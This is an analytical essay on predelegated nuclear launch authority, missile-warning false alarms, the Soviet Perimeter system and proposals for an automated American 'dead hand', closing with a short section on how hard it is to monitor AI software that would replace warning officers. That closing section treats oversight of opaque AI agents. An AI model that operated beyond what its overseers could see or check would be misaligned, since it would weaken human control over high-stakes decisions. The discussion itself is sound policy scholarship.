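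*Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which is SAC's copy as published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, set conditions on a commander's authority to use nuclear weapons. He had to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He held it only until he could reach the president or someone empowered to act for him. He could use the weapons only in "grave necessity", and if he retaliated from an ally's territory, he had to respect any agreement with its government.

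McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the updated rules in *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | Permitted targets | Duty to contact the president |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or from space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack |
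| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the US | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |

Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would explode in the upper atmosphere or over the open sea. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that the decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces. The ban on striking the Soviet Union in response to an attack overseas was meant to keep a fight over Berlin, for example, from automatically becoming an all-out war. It might have failed, because the 1960 war plan allowed little such restraint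 and nobody knew whether Soviet leaders would accept a limited nuclear war.

### What Kennedy's advisers found in 1961

General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, briefed Kennedy on the emergency procedures at about the time Kennedy took office. On 30 January 1961 Bundy sent Kennedy a memorandum on policies that needed review. He warned that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if a communications failure at either end of the line kept him from reaching the president.

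Daniel Ellsberg recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in Hawaii, was out of contact with Washington for part of almost every day. Felt had therefore passed launch authority to officers below him, who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. If Ellsberg is right, predelegation had spread to the lower-level officers whom Eisenhower wanted to exclude. Ellsberg's evidence is largely his recollection of what officers told him. It still illustrates an agency problem, because Felt had a practical reason to depart from the president's wishes and the secrecy of the instructions made it unlikely that any civilian would notice.

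Despite Bundy's warning, Kennedy tacitly reaffirmed Eisenhower's instructions, according to the National Security Archive, and the version Johnson approved in March 1964 was essentially the same. During the Cuban missile crisis, NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, had advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Kennedy's main reforms, the locks on weapons in Europe and a more flexible war plan, made it harder for a unit in the field to fire without orders but did not withdraw the top commanders' permission.

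Voters did not know that commanders had this authority. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater spoke about predelegation during the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

Four years later, Johnson's advisers found serious faults in the instructions. A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, so an officer who followed it might have destroyed a country that had not attacked. In October 1968 the advisers recommended that the plan allow a response against only one of the two countries, and that the United States answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

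The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the advance authority in 1976. The public does not know whether any remains. When the first documents appeared in 1998, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed.

### Permission to fire and the means to do it

Lewis and Tertrais's distinction between authority and ability applies to commanders as well as presidents. Giving a commander launch authority in advance works only if the commander also has the ability to launch, because a general with written permission but no unlocking codes can't fire. A crew with unlocked missiles can fire even without permission.

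Arceneaux classifies states by the ability to fire that they give commanders, because an officer who can fire is dangerous whatever his orders are. General Curtis LeMay, for example, who headed SAC until 1957, told a presidential commission that year that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. None of the four emergencies in Bundy's summary would have allowed a commander to strike Soviet territory before an attack, but SAC had the bombers to do it, and at that time no coded locks prevented it.

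For the same reason, a change of policy has limited effect. A president can revoke a permission by signing an order, but commanders will still be able to fire until someone changes the codes or takes away the weapons.

Feaver and Geers nevertheless prefer predelegation to the other ways of preparing for the president's death. One alternative, devolution, would pass command from the president to the secretary of defense and then down through the highest-ranking officers. It might be unconstitutional, and if communications kept failing and recovering, several people could each believe they were in charge. Predelegated instructions can be narrow, and the president can take command again when contact returns. Civilians formally keep control of the decision, but in practice their control depends on the commander's integrity. A general under attack may want to save his forces, while a politician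 might accept losing them to stop the war from growing.

### Why some states delegate and others do not

In a 1992 article on emerging nuclear nations, Feaver argued that leaders have reason to delegate launch authority if they expect too little time to decide or if an enemy could kill or isolate them, and reason to keep control if relations with their officers are bad. A state whose leaders can be cut off from their weapons may not have a force able to retaliate after an attack. Arceneaux (2023) notes in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that much writing on strategy treats such a force as easy to obtain.

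The American case fits Feaver's explanation, as expected, since he drew heavily on American history to build it. Truman distrusted the services and kept the bombs in civilian custody. Eisenhower, a former general, had great confidence in his commanders, and Soviet missiles were starting to threaten Washington. A Pentagon advisory board wrote in 1978 that a president in the capital would have to choose between commanding the forces until an attack killed him and trying to escape. The 1970s are harder to explain, because the government reportedly planned to take authority back from commanders even though Soviet submarines had shortened the warning time. Better communications might account for that, but officials were still debating predelegation as an answer to the same threat in the 1980s.

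Britain delegates through the letters of last resort. Each prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays locked in a safe on board and is normally destroyed unread. The reported choices include retaliating, holding back, placing the submarine under an ally's command and leaving the decision to the commander. The arrangement makes sense because the leadership is easy to kill and British governments trust the navy. Time pressure cannot explain it, since a submarine at sea can wait for days. The letters also address the problem of how much to reveal, because an enemy knows that killing the prime minister might not prevent retaliation but does not know what the letter says.

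Enemy missiles could also reach India's leaders within minutes, but they have kept much tighter control of their nuclear weapons. Civilians there have long been wary of giving the armed forces political influence, and a policy of retaliating only after a nuclear attack reduces the need to launch quickly. In January 2003 the government announced that only a council chaired by the prime minister could authorise nuclear use. It also said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, but not who was in them.

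The comparison between Britain and India suggests that trust in officers matters a good deal when leaders are similarly exposed, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

Feaver's explanation does not clearly predict whether Pakistan would delegate launch authority. Neighbouring India has stronger conventional forces, and Pakistan has built short-range nuclear missiles that advancing troops might capture early in a war. Both facts favour delegation. But Feaver assumes that civilians decide how far to trust the military, whereas Pakistan's military has long been heavily involved in politics and runs the arsenal. Arceneaux thinks Pakistan probably does give field commanders some advance authority. Pakistani officials say that central command controls all the weapons, including the short-range ones. Both accounts could be correct if control is conditional, with officials describing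 peacetime and Arceneaux describing a crisis, but outsiders cannot check this.

Narang had complained that existing theories left unclear which pressure prevails when several conflict. Arceneaux considers the pressures in order. He first asks whether a state has a neighbour with much stronger conventional forces. If so, he expects it to rule out assertive control, because the fear that a field commander might use nuclear weapons helps to deter an invasion. France put short-range nuclear weapons under its First Army during the Cold War for this purpose. Arceneaux then asks whether the regime faces threats at home, such as a coup, which give leaders a reason to keep the weapons away from rivals. Last, he considers how much autonomy the military has.

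Feaver later wrote a chapter on regional powers with Arceneaux for Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror*. According to a summary by NDU Press (2024), they find that such states base their decisions on their own strategic surroundings, nuclear strategies and domestic politics, rather than simply following the superpowers' example. This explanation is probably more accurate than one based on a single cause, but it is less useful for prediction.

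### Advance authority in cyber conflict

Feaver and Geers wrote about nuclear predelegation in 2017 to help answer the newer question of whether military hackers should be allowed to act without asking first. They see three similarities between nuclear and cyber attacks: both can be very fast, both can come by surprise, and both involve technical matters that few political leaders understand. Cyber attacks may be so fast that even a commander on the spot has no time to respond, so they think some automated defence is inevitable.

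The differences between nuclear and cyber attacks are reasons for caution about giving commanders authority in advance to respond to cyber attacks. The origin of a ballistic missile is clear, but investigators may never identify a hacker. Cyber attacks are also far less destructive and their effects are often reversible, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of giving up control. After malicious code spread through US military networks in 2008, the Pentagon banned removable flash drives worldwide, a step that did not require knowing who was responsible.

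Taken together, their nuclear and cyber arguments support advance authority on these conditions:

- Commanders cannot reach their leaders, or the delay would cause irreparable harm.
- The action is defensive, preferably with effects limited to the defender's own territory or networks.
- Leaders fully understand the instructions, and commanders keep to them.
- Commanders know who attacked them before they retaliate significantly, though they may block an attack from an unknown source.
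- A cyber counterstrike obeys the laws of war and does as little damage to anything else as possible.
- The government makes the rules as public as security allows.
- Leaders take the authority back once they can communicate again.

Eisenhower's air-defence rules meet most of these conditions. His instructions for retaliating against the Soviet Union do not meet the second, and he kept both sets of rules too secret to meet the sixth. The condition about leaders' understanding is easy to underestimate. Feaver and Geers warn that politicians and officers come to interpret the rules differently over time, and that a crisis is a bad time to discover the difference.

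They expected political leaders to be as nervous about cyber predelegation as about nuclear predelegation. A year later, President Trump signed a classified directive that reportedly let the defense secretary approve some offensive cyber operations without seeking White House approval. Leaders evidently delegate more readily when a mistake would not kill millions of people.

### What the written permission left to the officer

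Eisenhower spent two years tightening the wording, but much still depended on how a commander read it. The instructions to the Atlantic commander required him to prepare every possible means of communication beforehand and to use them all to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. The sentence as released lets an officer treat a loss of communications as a sign of war, though the censored text around it may have required other evidence too.

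How strongly a loss of contact with Washington suggests an attack depends on what else is happening. Suppose a headquarters is out of contact a fifth of the time for ordinary reasons, and an attack would cut contact nine times out of ten. If the chance of an attack that day is otherwise one in 100,000, losing contact raises it only to about one in 22,000. In a crisis where the chance was already one in ten, losing contact would raise it to one in three. A sensible officer would make this adjustment from the news and his own experience without being told to, but a machine would make it only if someone had built it in, along with an estimate of how dangerous the crisis was.

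Other phrases in the documents leave similar gaps.

| Wording or condition | What the officer had to judge | What a machine's rule would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| A "major assault" on major forces | When a border clash has become a war | A threshold in troops, losses or territory |
| Contact with the president is impossible | When to stop trying | Which links to test, and for how long |
| The enemy "identified as responsible" | Whether the evidence is good enough | Which evidence counts, and the required confidence |
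| Only as many weapons as are necessary | How much force is enough | Targets and weapons for every case |
| Authority ends when contact returns | Whether a brief or garbled call counts | What cancels the authority, and what happens to bombers already on their way |

Engineers could probably turn most of these conditions into numbers, though the president would need to approve the numbers for the decision to remain presidential. "Grave necessity" is harder, because the officer must compare the danger to the country with the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Someone would have to make that comparison in advance for every situation the machine might encounter. The Furtherance plan shows how flawed such advance decisions can be, even when experienced people write them and have years to revise the text.

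Leaving these matters to officers was dangerous because, as LeMay's remark suggests, some of them would have stretched the rules, while a machine could be built to stay within them. But the same freedom let commanders do less than the rules permitted. Eisenhower's instructions allowed them to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances but did not order them to. Even when every condition was met, an officer could wait another hour because something seemed wrong. For a machine to do the same, its designers would have to decide what should count as a reason to wait.

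## Missile warning and automatic retaliation by machine

Eisenhower's instructions left a commander free to wait if something seemed wrong. Officers in warning centres have needed the same freedom, because their equipment has several times falsely indicated a nuclear attack. Four of these false alarms, in 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983, dominate the debate over whether a machine could do the officers' job.

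### The moon, a training tape and a faulty chip

On 5 October 1960 NORAD's new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the moon rising over Norway and signalled a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the stated certainty as 99.9 per cent. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the signals indicated dozens of missiles, and NORAD went to its highest level of alert. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked the chief of intelligence where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. In the version told by Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Slemon learned that Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, decided that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack with its leader there, and called off the alert.

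It is not clear how long Slemon and his colleagues were in doubt. A popular 1973 book, excerpted by the Danish peace archive Det danske Fredsakademi, puts the time at twenty minutes. But the book calls the radar by the name of a communications network in Alaska, so its other details deserve little trust.

By 1979 a computer network linked NORAD's warning systems. The National Security Archive dates the network from 1972. On 9 November 1979 a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack, and the network sent the simulated data to other command posts as if they were real. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that some officers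 were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that they learned from the radar sites that no missiles had been detected. Another account by the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the uncertainty lasted six minutes, until satellite data failed to confirm the attack.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to doubt because the missile counts did not look like a real attack. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980* reports that screens at the command posts showed 2 missiles, then none, then 200. A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the error. NORAD's computer regularly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. A call to NORAD established within minutes that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, but some bomber crews had already started their engines.

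The best-known detail of that night may be wrong. Kimball (2019) writes that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a call at 3 a.m. to tell him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. But notes taken at the time by the assistant, General William Odom, raise doubts about whether he made such a call. Brzezinski may have merged two false alarms in his memory.

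In a memo to Carter about the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally mislead people. He assured Carter that nobody would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data, Time reported when the memo became public. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which published the memo, quotes Brown's reason, that "human safeguards" would prevent it.

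In each case, people used information the equipment had not taken into account: where Khrushchev was, what the radar crews could see, or how a real attack would unfold. Engineers can add some of these checks afterwards. After the 1979 false alarm, they made it impossible to run training tapes on the main system, but this did not prevent a faulty chip from causing another false alarm seven months later.

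### Petrov's choice in 1983

The 1983 alarm came at a much worse time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, and Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing a first strike. On the night of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites when the system indicated incoming American missiles, eventually counting five. The Irregular Warfare Center writes that the alert carried the highest level of confidence and that procedure required Petrov to report it.

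Petrov doubted the warning for two reasons. He could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, according to a press account on the National Security Archive's site. He also knew the system was new and untested, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Petrov later told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure nothing had happened.

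Accounts differ on what he did in the meantime. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and to the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Delegating Destruction*, he did not report the warning up the chain of command. The Irregular Warfare Center says he called army headquarters but reported a malfunction. Both accounts might describe the same call, since reporting a malfunction is not reporting an attack. But his superiors could have questioned his judgement only if he called them.

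The larger disagreement is over what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) says that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching. Schwartz and Horowitz make the more cautious claim that a report could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation. Russia's mission to the United Nations denied even that possibility in 2006, saying that Soviet leaders would never have considered a launch on the data of a single system. Russia had a reason to say so, but ground radars would have found no missiles a few minutes later. Nobody can now establish whether Petrov's superiors would have waited for the radars or been too frightened to, and much of the evidence for Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov himself.

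### How much an alarm proves

Officers were right to doubt their equipment for a statistical reason too. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, one would expect a single attack and about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would therefore be real. In symbols, the chance that an alarm means an attack is

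(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. The system is right on 99.9 per cent of peaceful days, yet nearly all of its alarms are false, because peaceful days are so much more common than attacks. The certainty that accompanied the 1960 alarm may have measured how closely the echoes resembled missiles. It could not have told Slemon how likely an attack was unless someone had also worked out how often the radar would see such echoes in peacetime.

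The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes the original example in one respect.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms come on 1 day in 100,000 | 50% |
| A crisis raises the day's chance of attack to 1 in 100 | 91% |
| A second, independent system of the same quality must agree | 91% |
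| A second system must agree, but a tenth of the false alarms affect both | 9% |

Adding a second source of warning that fails for different reasons helps far more than making a detector more sensitive, which does little, so the Pentagon wants both satellites and radar to confirm an attack. Most of the benefit is lost if one fault can make both appear to show an attack. The 1979 tape was such a fault for anyone who looked only at the computer displays, because the false data entered the system after the sensors. Officers avoided being misled by asking the sensor sites directly.

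The crisis row supports neither side of the debate about automation. An alarm is more likely to be true in a crisis, so an officer who ignored it would be taking a much greater risk. But leaders are also most likely to hand control to a machine in a crisis, when a false alarm would be hardest to recognise.

The effect of Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles can be calculated the same way. Suppose one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that. Seeing only five then makes an attack 50 times less likely relative to a false alarm. In the crisis example, the chance of a real attack falls from 91 per cent to about 17 per cent. That is still frighteningly high, and a surprise strike on the Soviet leadership might have started with only a few missiles.

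### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, to retaliate if a nuclear attack killed Soviet leaders or cut them off. The reported sequence below comes mainly from Schwartz and Horowitz, with the last step from a later article by the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin.

1. Leaders switch the system on, presumably in a crisis. Until then it cannot start a launch.
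2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its communications link to the leadership still works. If it does, the leaders keep the decision.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.
5. Special rockets take off and transmit launch codes to the remaining nuclear forces, which then fire.

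Sources disagree about the fourth step. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks), Lowther and McGiffin describe no such official and say that the loss of contact leads to the launch of the rockets. Andersen, in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, also describes the system as fully automatic. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, calls it semiautomated, which agrees better with Schwartz and Horowitz.

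Nearly everything outsiders know about how Perimeter works comes from a few former Soviet officers and designers who spoke to Western researchers after the Cold War. The best known was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on nuclear command. With so little evidence, outsiders can't be sure of the exact conditions under which it operates, who may switch it on, or whether the official in the bunker may refuse to fire. The system's present state is just as uncertain. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and Viktor Yesin, who commanded them in the 1990s, later said that Russia had improved it. Both men had an interest in making Russian retaliation seem certain. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, mentions media claims that Perimeter now uses AI but does not vouch for them.

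If the description is right, Perimeter resembles the advance authority that Eisenhower gave his commanders, with sensors checking some of the conditions. It is better protected against false alarms than a system that fires on warning. The satellite error that Petrov faced could not have met its conditions, which include ground shock and radiation, because sunlight on clouds produces neither. Its rules are still crude, because one nuclear explosion and a broken communications link might result from an accident, or from a limited war that leaders on both sides were trying to stop. An official in a sealed bunker would have little means of finding out whether either had happened.

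Lowther and McGiffin think Soviet leaders may have wanted Perimeter partly so that they could still retaliate after absorbing a first strike. This is the most persuasive argument for such a system, because a leader who is confident that someone will retaliate has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. It also makes the Soviet government's secrecy easier to understand, since a system could reassure Soviet leaders even if the enemy did not know about it and so was not deterred by it. The American public heard little about Perimeter until Blair, the former launch officer, wrote about it in 1993.

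### Automatic retaliation as a threat

Theorists of deterrence see a different use for automatic retaliation, which is to make the threat of firing back more believable. Once a country has suffered a nuclear attack, firing back saves none of its people and may bring a second salvo, so an enemy might hope that the country's leaders would lose their nerve. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because only the other driver can still swerve. A machine that retaliates automatically would likewise remove the leaders' choice to back down.

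Schelling imagined the machine as a "little black box". As Johnson explains the argument, an enemy who knows exactly what will set off the box gains nothing by testing the owner's courage, so the dangerous period of the crisis should be shorter. Johnson also notes that a leader may find it easier to back down when nobody on the other side can call off the threat, because doing so is less of a personal defeat.

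Automatic retaliation can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about the machine, believes that it is switched on and understands what will trigger it. All three conditions are hard to meet. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no government would show an enemy the source code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. Governments would also be tempted to bluff, to get the benefits of automation without the risk. An enemy who suspected a bluff might then refuse to back down when the machine was really on.

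Human leaders may not need a machine to make their threat of retaliation credible, either. Johnson cites research on the psychology of revenge suggesting that people readily retaliate even when they have nothing to gain. If enemies already expect that, a machine adds little to the threat, but it adds the danger of error and of sabotage, because a hacker might set it off or disable it. Johnson also objects that once the machine is on, the choice between war and peace depends on whether the right or the wrong combination of circumstances happens to come up that day. He argues, too, that handing over the decision would violate just-war theory, which requires that a proper authority decide on war.

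A simple calculation compares the risk of error with the gain in deterrence. If a machine launches whenever the warning system in the earlier example gives an alarm, and leaders switch it on for a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁰). Assuming the two kinds of war are equally bad, the machine is worth having only if it lowers the chance of a deliberate attack during the crisis by more than 3 percentage points. A machine that waited for nuclear explosions would make far fewer errors and be easier to justify. But it would also be slower, and speed is the main stated purpose of the best-known American proposal.

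### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, who both taught nuclear deterrence to the US Air Force, made that proposal in 2019 in *America Needs a Dead Hand*. They first argue that warning times have shrunk. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, but missiles cut the warning to half an hour or less. Russia and China are now developing hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and low-flying cruise missiles that are hard to detect by radar. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. An enemy could use such weapons to destroy the command network before the president had made a decision.

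They consider three other options before turning to AI. The United States could make its forces strong enough to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, but the attack would still kill many Americans, possibly including the country's leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, which they call antithetical to American values but perhaps preferable to destruction. Or it could place its own fast weapons close to its adversaries, to put them under the same pressure and get them to agree to arms control. This could fail if one power refused to negotiate.

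The fourth option is a system that would detect an attack, choose a response from those the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would select the response from its own assessment of the attack. They also admit that AI has failed often, and that it cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program can learn Go. They say that getting the United States to face the problem of time matters more to them than which option it picks.

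Most of the reaction was critical. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) explained that they had chosen a provocative title to draw readers to the subject. The follow-up article, written five years after the first, is more specific. A newly elected president would work through many possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data quickly and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy so. The system would then match an incoming strike to the nearest scenario and authorise the response. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would step in if they did not.

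The most attractive part of the plan is the peacetime rehearsal of the president's choices. Lowther and McGiffin observe that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president under attack would be making the decision for the first time. Rehearsal would improve on that even if no computer stored the answers.

The automatic mode is much harder to defend. Requiring several algorithms to agree protects against a flaw in one of them, but not against false data that all of them receive. In 1979, even differently designed algorithms might well have all reported an attack, because the tape simulated one. The uncertainty that day lasted six minutes, and Lowther and McGiffin expect a president to have six minutes at most. A system fast enough to respond within that time could have fired before anyone discovered the tape.

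The president's choices would also cover only the scenarios the advisers had thought of. Someone would have to define which scenario was "closest" to a real attack, and a small difference might turn a limited reply into an enormous one. Lowther and McGiffin say their system avoids giving AI the authority to decide. That describes manual mode fairly. In automatic mode, software would decide whether the hypothetical attack for which the president had chosen a response was now taking place.

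Shorter warning does not make automatic retaliation necessary for a country whose submarines would survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to strike back have less reason to take risks with AI. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, says the discussion will explain why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. The remaining worry for the United States is that an attack might kill everyone authorized to order retaliation. It could address that risk without a machine by giving commanders authority in advance or by better protecting the line of succession.

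### Testing automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz provide some of the only experimental evidence on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO countries if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, President Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order. The experiment did not ask about retaliation for a nuclear attack.

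The researchers ran the experiment three times in Britain. The table shows how answers to the automated and ordinary threats differed.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **What each person read** | One version | One version, with milder wording | Both versions, in random order |
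| **Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| **Support for defying the threat** | Lower | Lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
| **Expected chance of accidental nuclear use** | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. The wording may have exaggerated the difference, since it stressed that a computer and not Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line for the later studies. The effect on belief persisted among the public, but the effect on willingness to back down was too uncertain to count as a finding.

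The members of Parliament were less willing to defy an automated threat, although they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less sure of their estimate for a new technology, and that nobody can bargain with a computer. Or the legislators may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation. The legislators' answers do not support the original theory's claim that automation works by making threats more believable.

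The results also call for caution because each legislator read both versions, so some may have noticed the comparison and answered accordingly. The legislators also learned from the automated version that the machine was definitely on, so they did not have to consider a possible bluff, as a real government would. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects of 9 to 13 points meaningful but modest.

The finding gives little support to a purely defensive dead hand, because the scenario concerns an invader trying to keep what it has taken. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that a country like Russia may be tempted to make such a threat, and that NATO countries should prepare for it without copying it. They recommend rehearsing a response, strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike and threatening sanctions against any state that automates its launch decisions. They also favour a binding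 ban, though they doubt that anyone could verify it.

### Human departures from procedure

In *Salvific User Error*, published in the IISS journal *Survival* 68.2 (April–May 2026), Nathan Orlando argues that human judgement has been crucial in averting nuclear war, and that people have prevented disaster by departing from procedure. A machine that always followed its instructions would remove that protection. Arguments for automatic retaliation, by contrast, treat human hesitation as a weakness.

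Petrov fits this description well, at least if procedure required him to report an attack. In the terms of agency theory, he departed from his instructions but served their purpose, since Soviet leaders did not want a false alarm caused by a reflection to lead to their country's destruction. The American cases fit less well, because Slemon's job was to judge whether the warning was real, and the officers who checked the displays against the sensors in 1979 and 1980 were doing what was expected of them.

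A machine that required confirmation from both satellites and radar would have rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980, provided it took its data directly from the sensors, and probably the one Petrov saw. It would have had more trouble in 1960, when the United States had no working network of warning satellites and the radar itself mistook the moon for missiles. Slemon's question about Khrushchev was useful because nobody had thought of it beforehand. This part of Orlando's case is hard to answer with better engineering, because designers can guard only against errors they foresee, and they did not foresee that the radar would pick up the moon.

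Defenders of procedure can point out that people also depart from it in dangerous ways. Technicians used their own judgement when they improvised ways around the Minuteman safeguards during the Cuban missile crisis, and so did General LeMay when he spoke of striking Soviet bombers on the ground. Freedom to disobey is safest when it allows an officer to withhold a launch but never to start one. Even then, an officer might withhold a retaliatory strike that leaders had lawfully ordered.

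### What the false alarms cannot settle

Every alarm in this history was false, so these cases do not show how people would respond to a real one, or whether human doubt would then be disastrous or harmless. An officer who disbelieved every warning, or a machine that was unable to launch, would have done as well as Slemon and Petrov.

The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember alarms that officers handled well. Petrov's story spread because it has a hero. An alarm handled badly enough might have led to a nuclear war that left nobody to record it. Less dramatic alarms are mostly forgotten. On 3 October 1979, five weeks before the training tape alarm, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, as the National Security Archive has documented. Marshal Shulman, a senior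 adviser at the State Department, complained after the November alarm that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing. The Soviet record is much thinner than the American one, and outsiders know almost nothing about false alarms in most other nuclear states.

Four successes would prove little even if nobody had selected them. If people misjudged half of all serious alarms, they would still get four in a row right about 6 per cent of the time. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater provided somewhat better evidence in 1980, when they reported that over 18 months NORAD had dealt with 147 false signals serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks. None led to war. If the signals were all alike and independent, that record would make a failure rate above about 2 per cent unlikely. But with nearly a hundred signals a year,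 a 2 per cent rate would still mean about two failures annually. Most of the 147 were probably easy to dismiss, so they are even weaker evidence of how people would judge a convincing alarm in the middle of a crisis.

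## What happens to monitoring when the agent is a machine

A government that gave a warning officer's job to software would still depend on an agent whose work it could not fully see. Only part of Feaver's model applies to software, because officers in the model obey partly from fear of punishment, and software has no such fear unless someone builds it in. Lawyers and computer scientists have begun to apply principal-agent theory to commercial AI agents, mostly without nuclear weapons in mind. Applying their work to nuclear command, or Feaver's terms to a machine, is an inference.

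### Selecting and watching software

According to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), both hidden information and hidden action arise with AI agents. An officer's hidden information includes loyalty and judgement, while a warning system's would include how the software responds to untested inputs. Even its developer may not know this because, as Lin (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a trained model's knowledge consists of a vast number of numerical parameters, which people generally cannot translate into understandable rules.

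For a machine, testing therefore takes the place of selection. The Pentagon screens the people who handle nuclear weapons and keeps monitoring them because people change, and software can change much faster. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an artificial agent can change after delegation. One update from a supplier could alter every copy overnight, and tests of the old version would then prove little about the new one.

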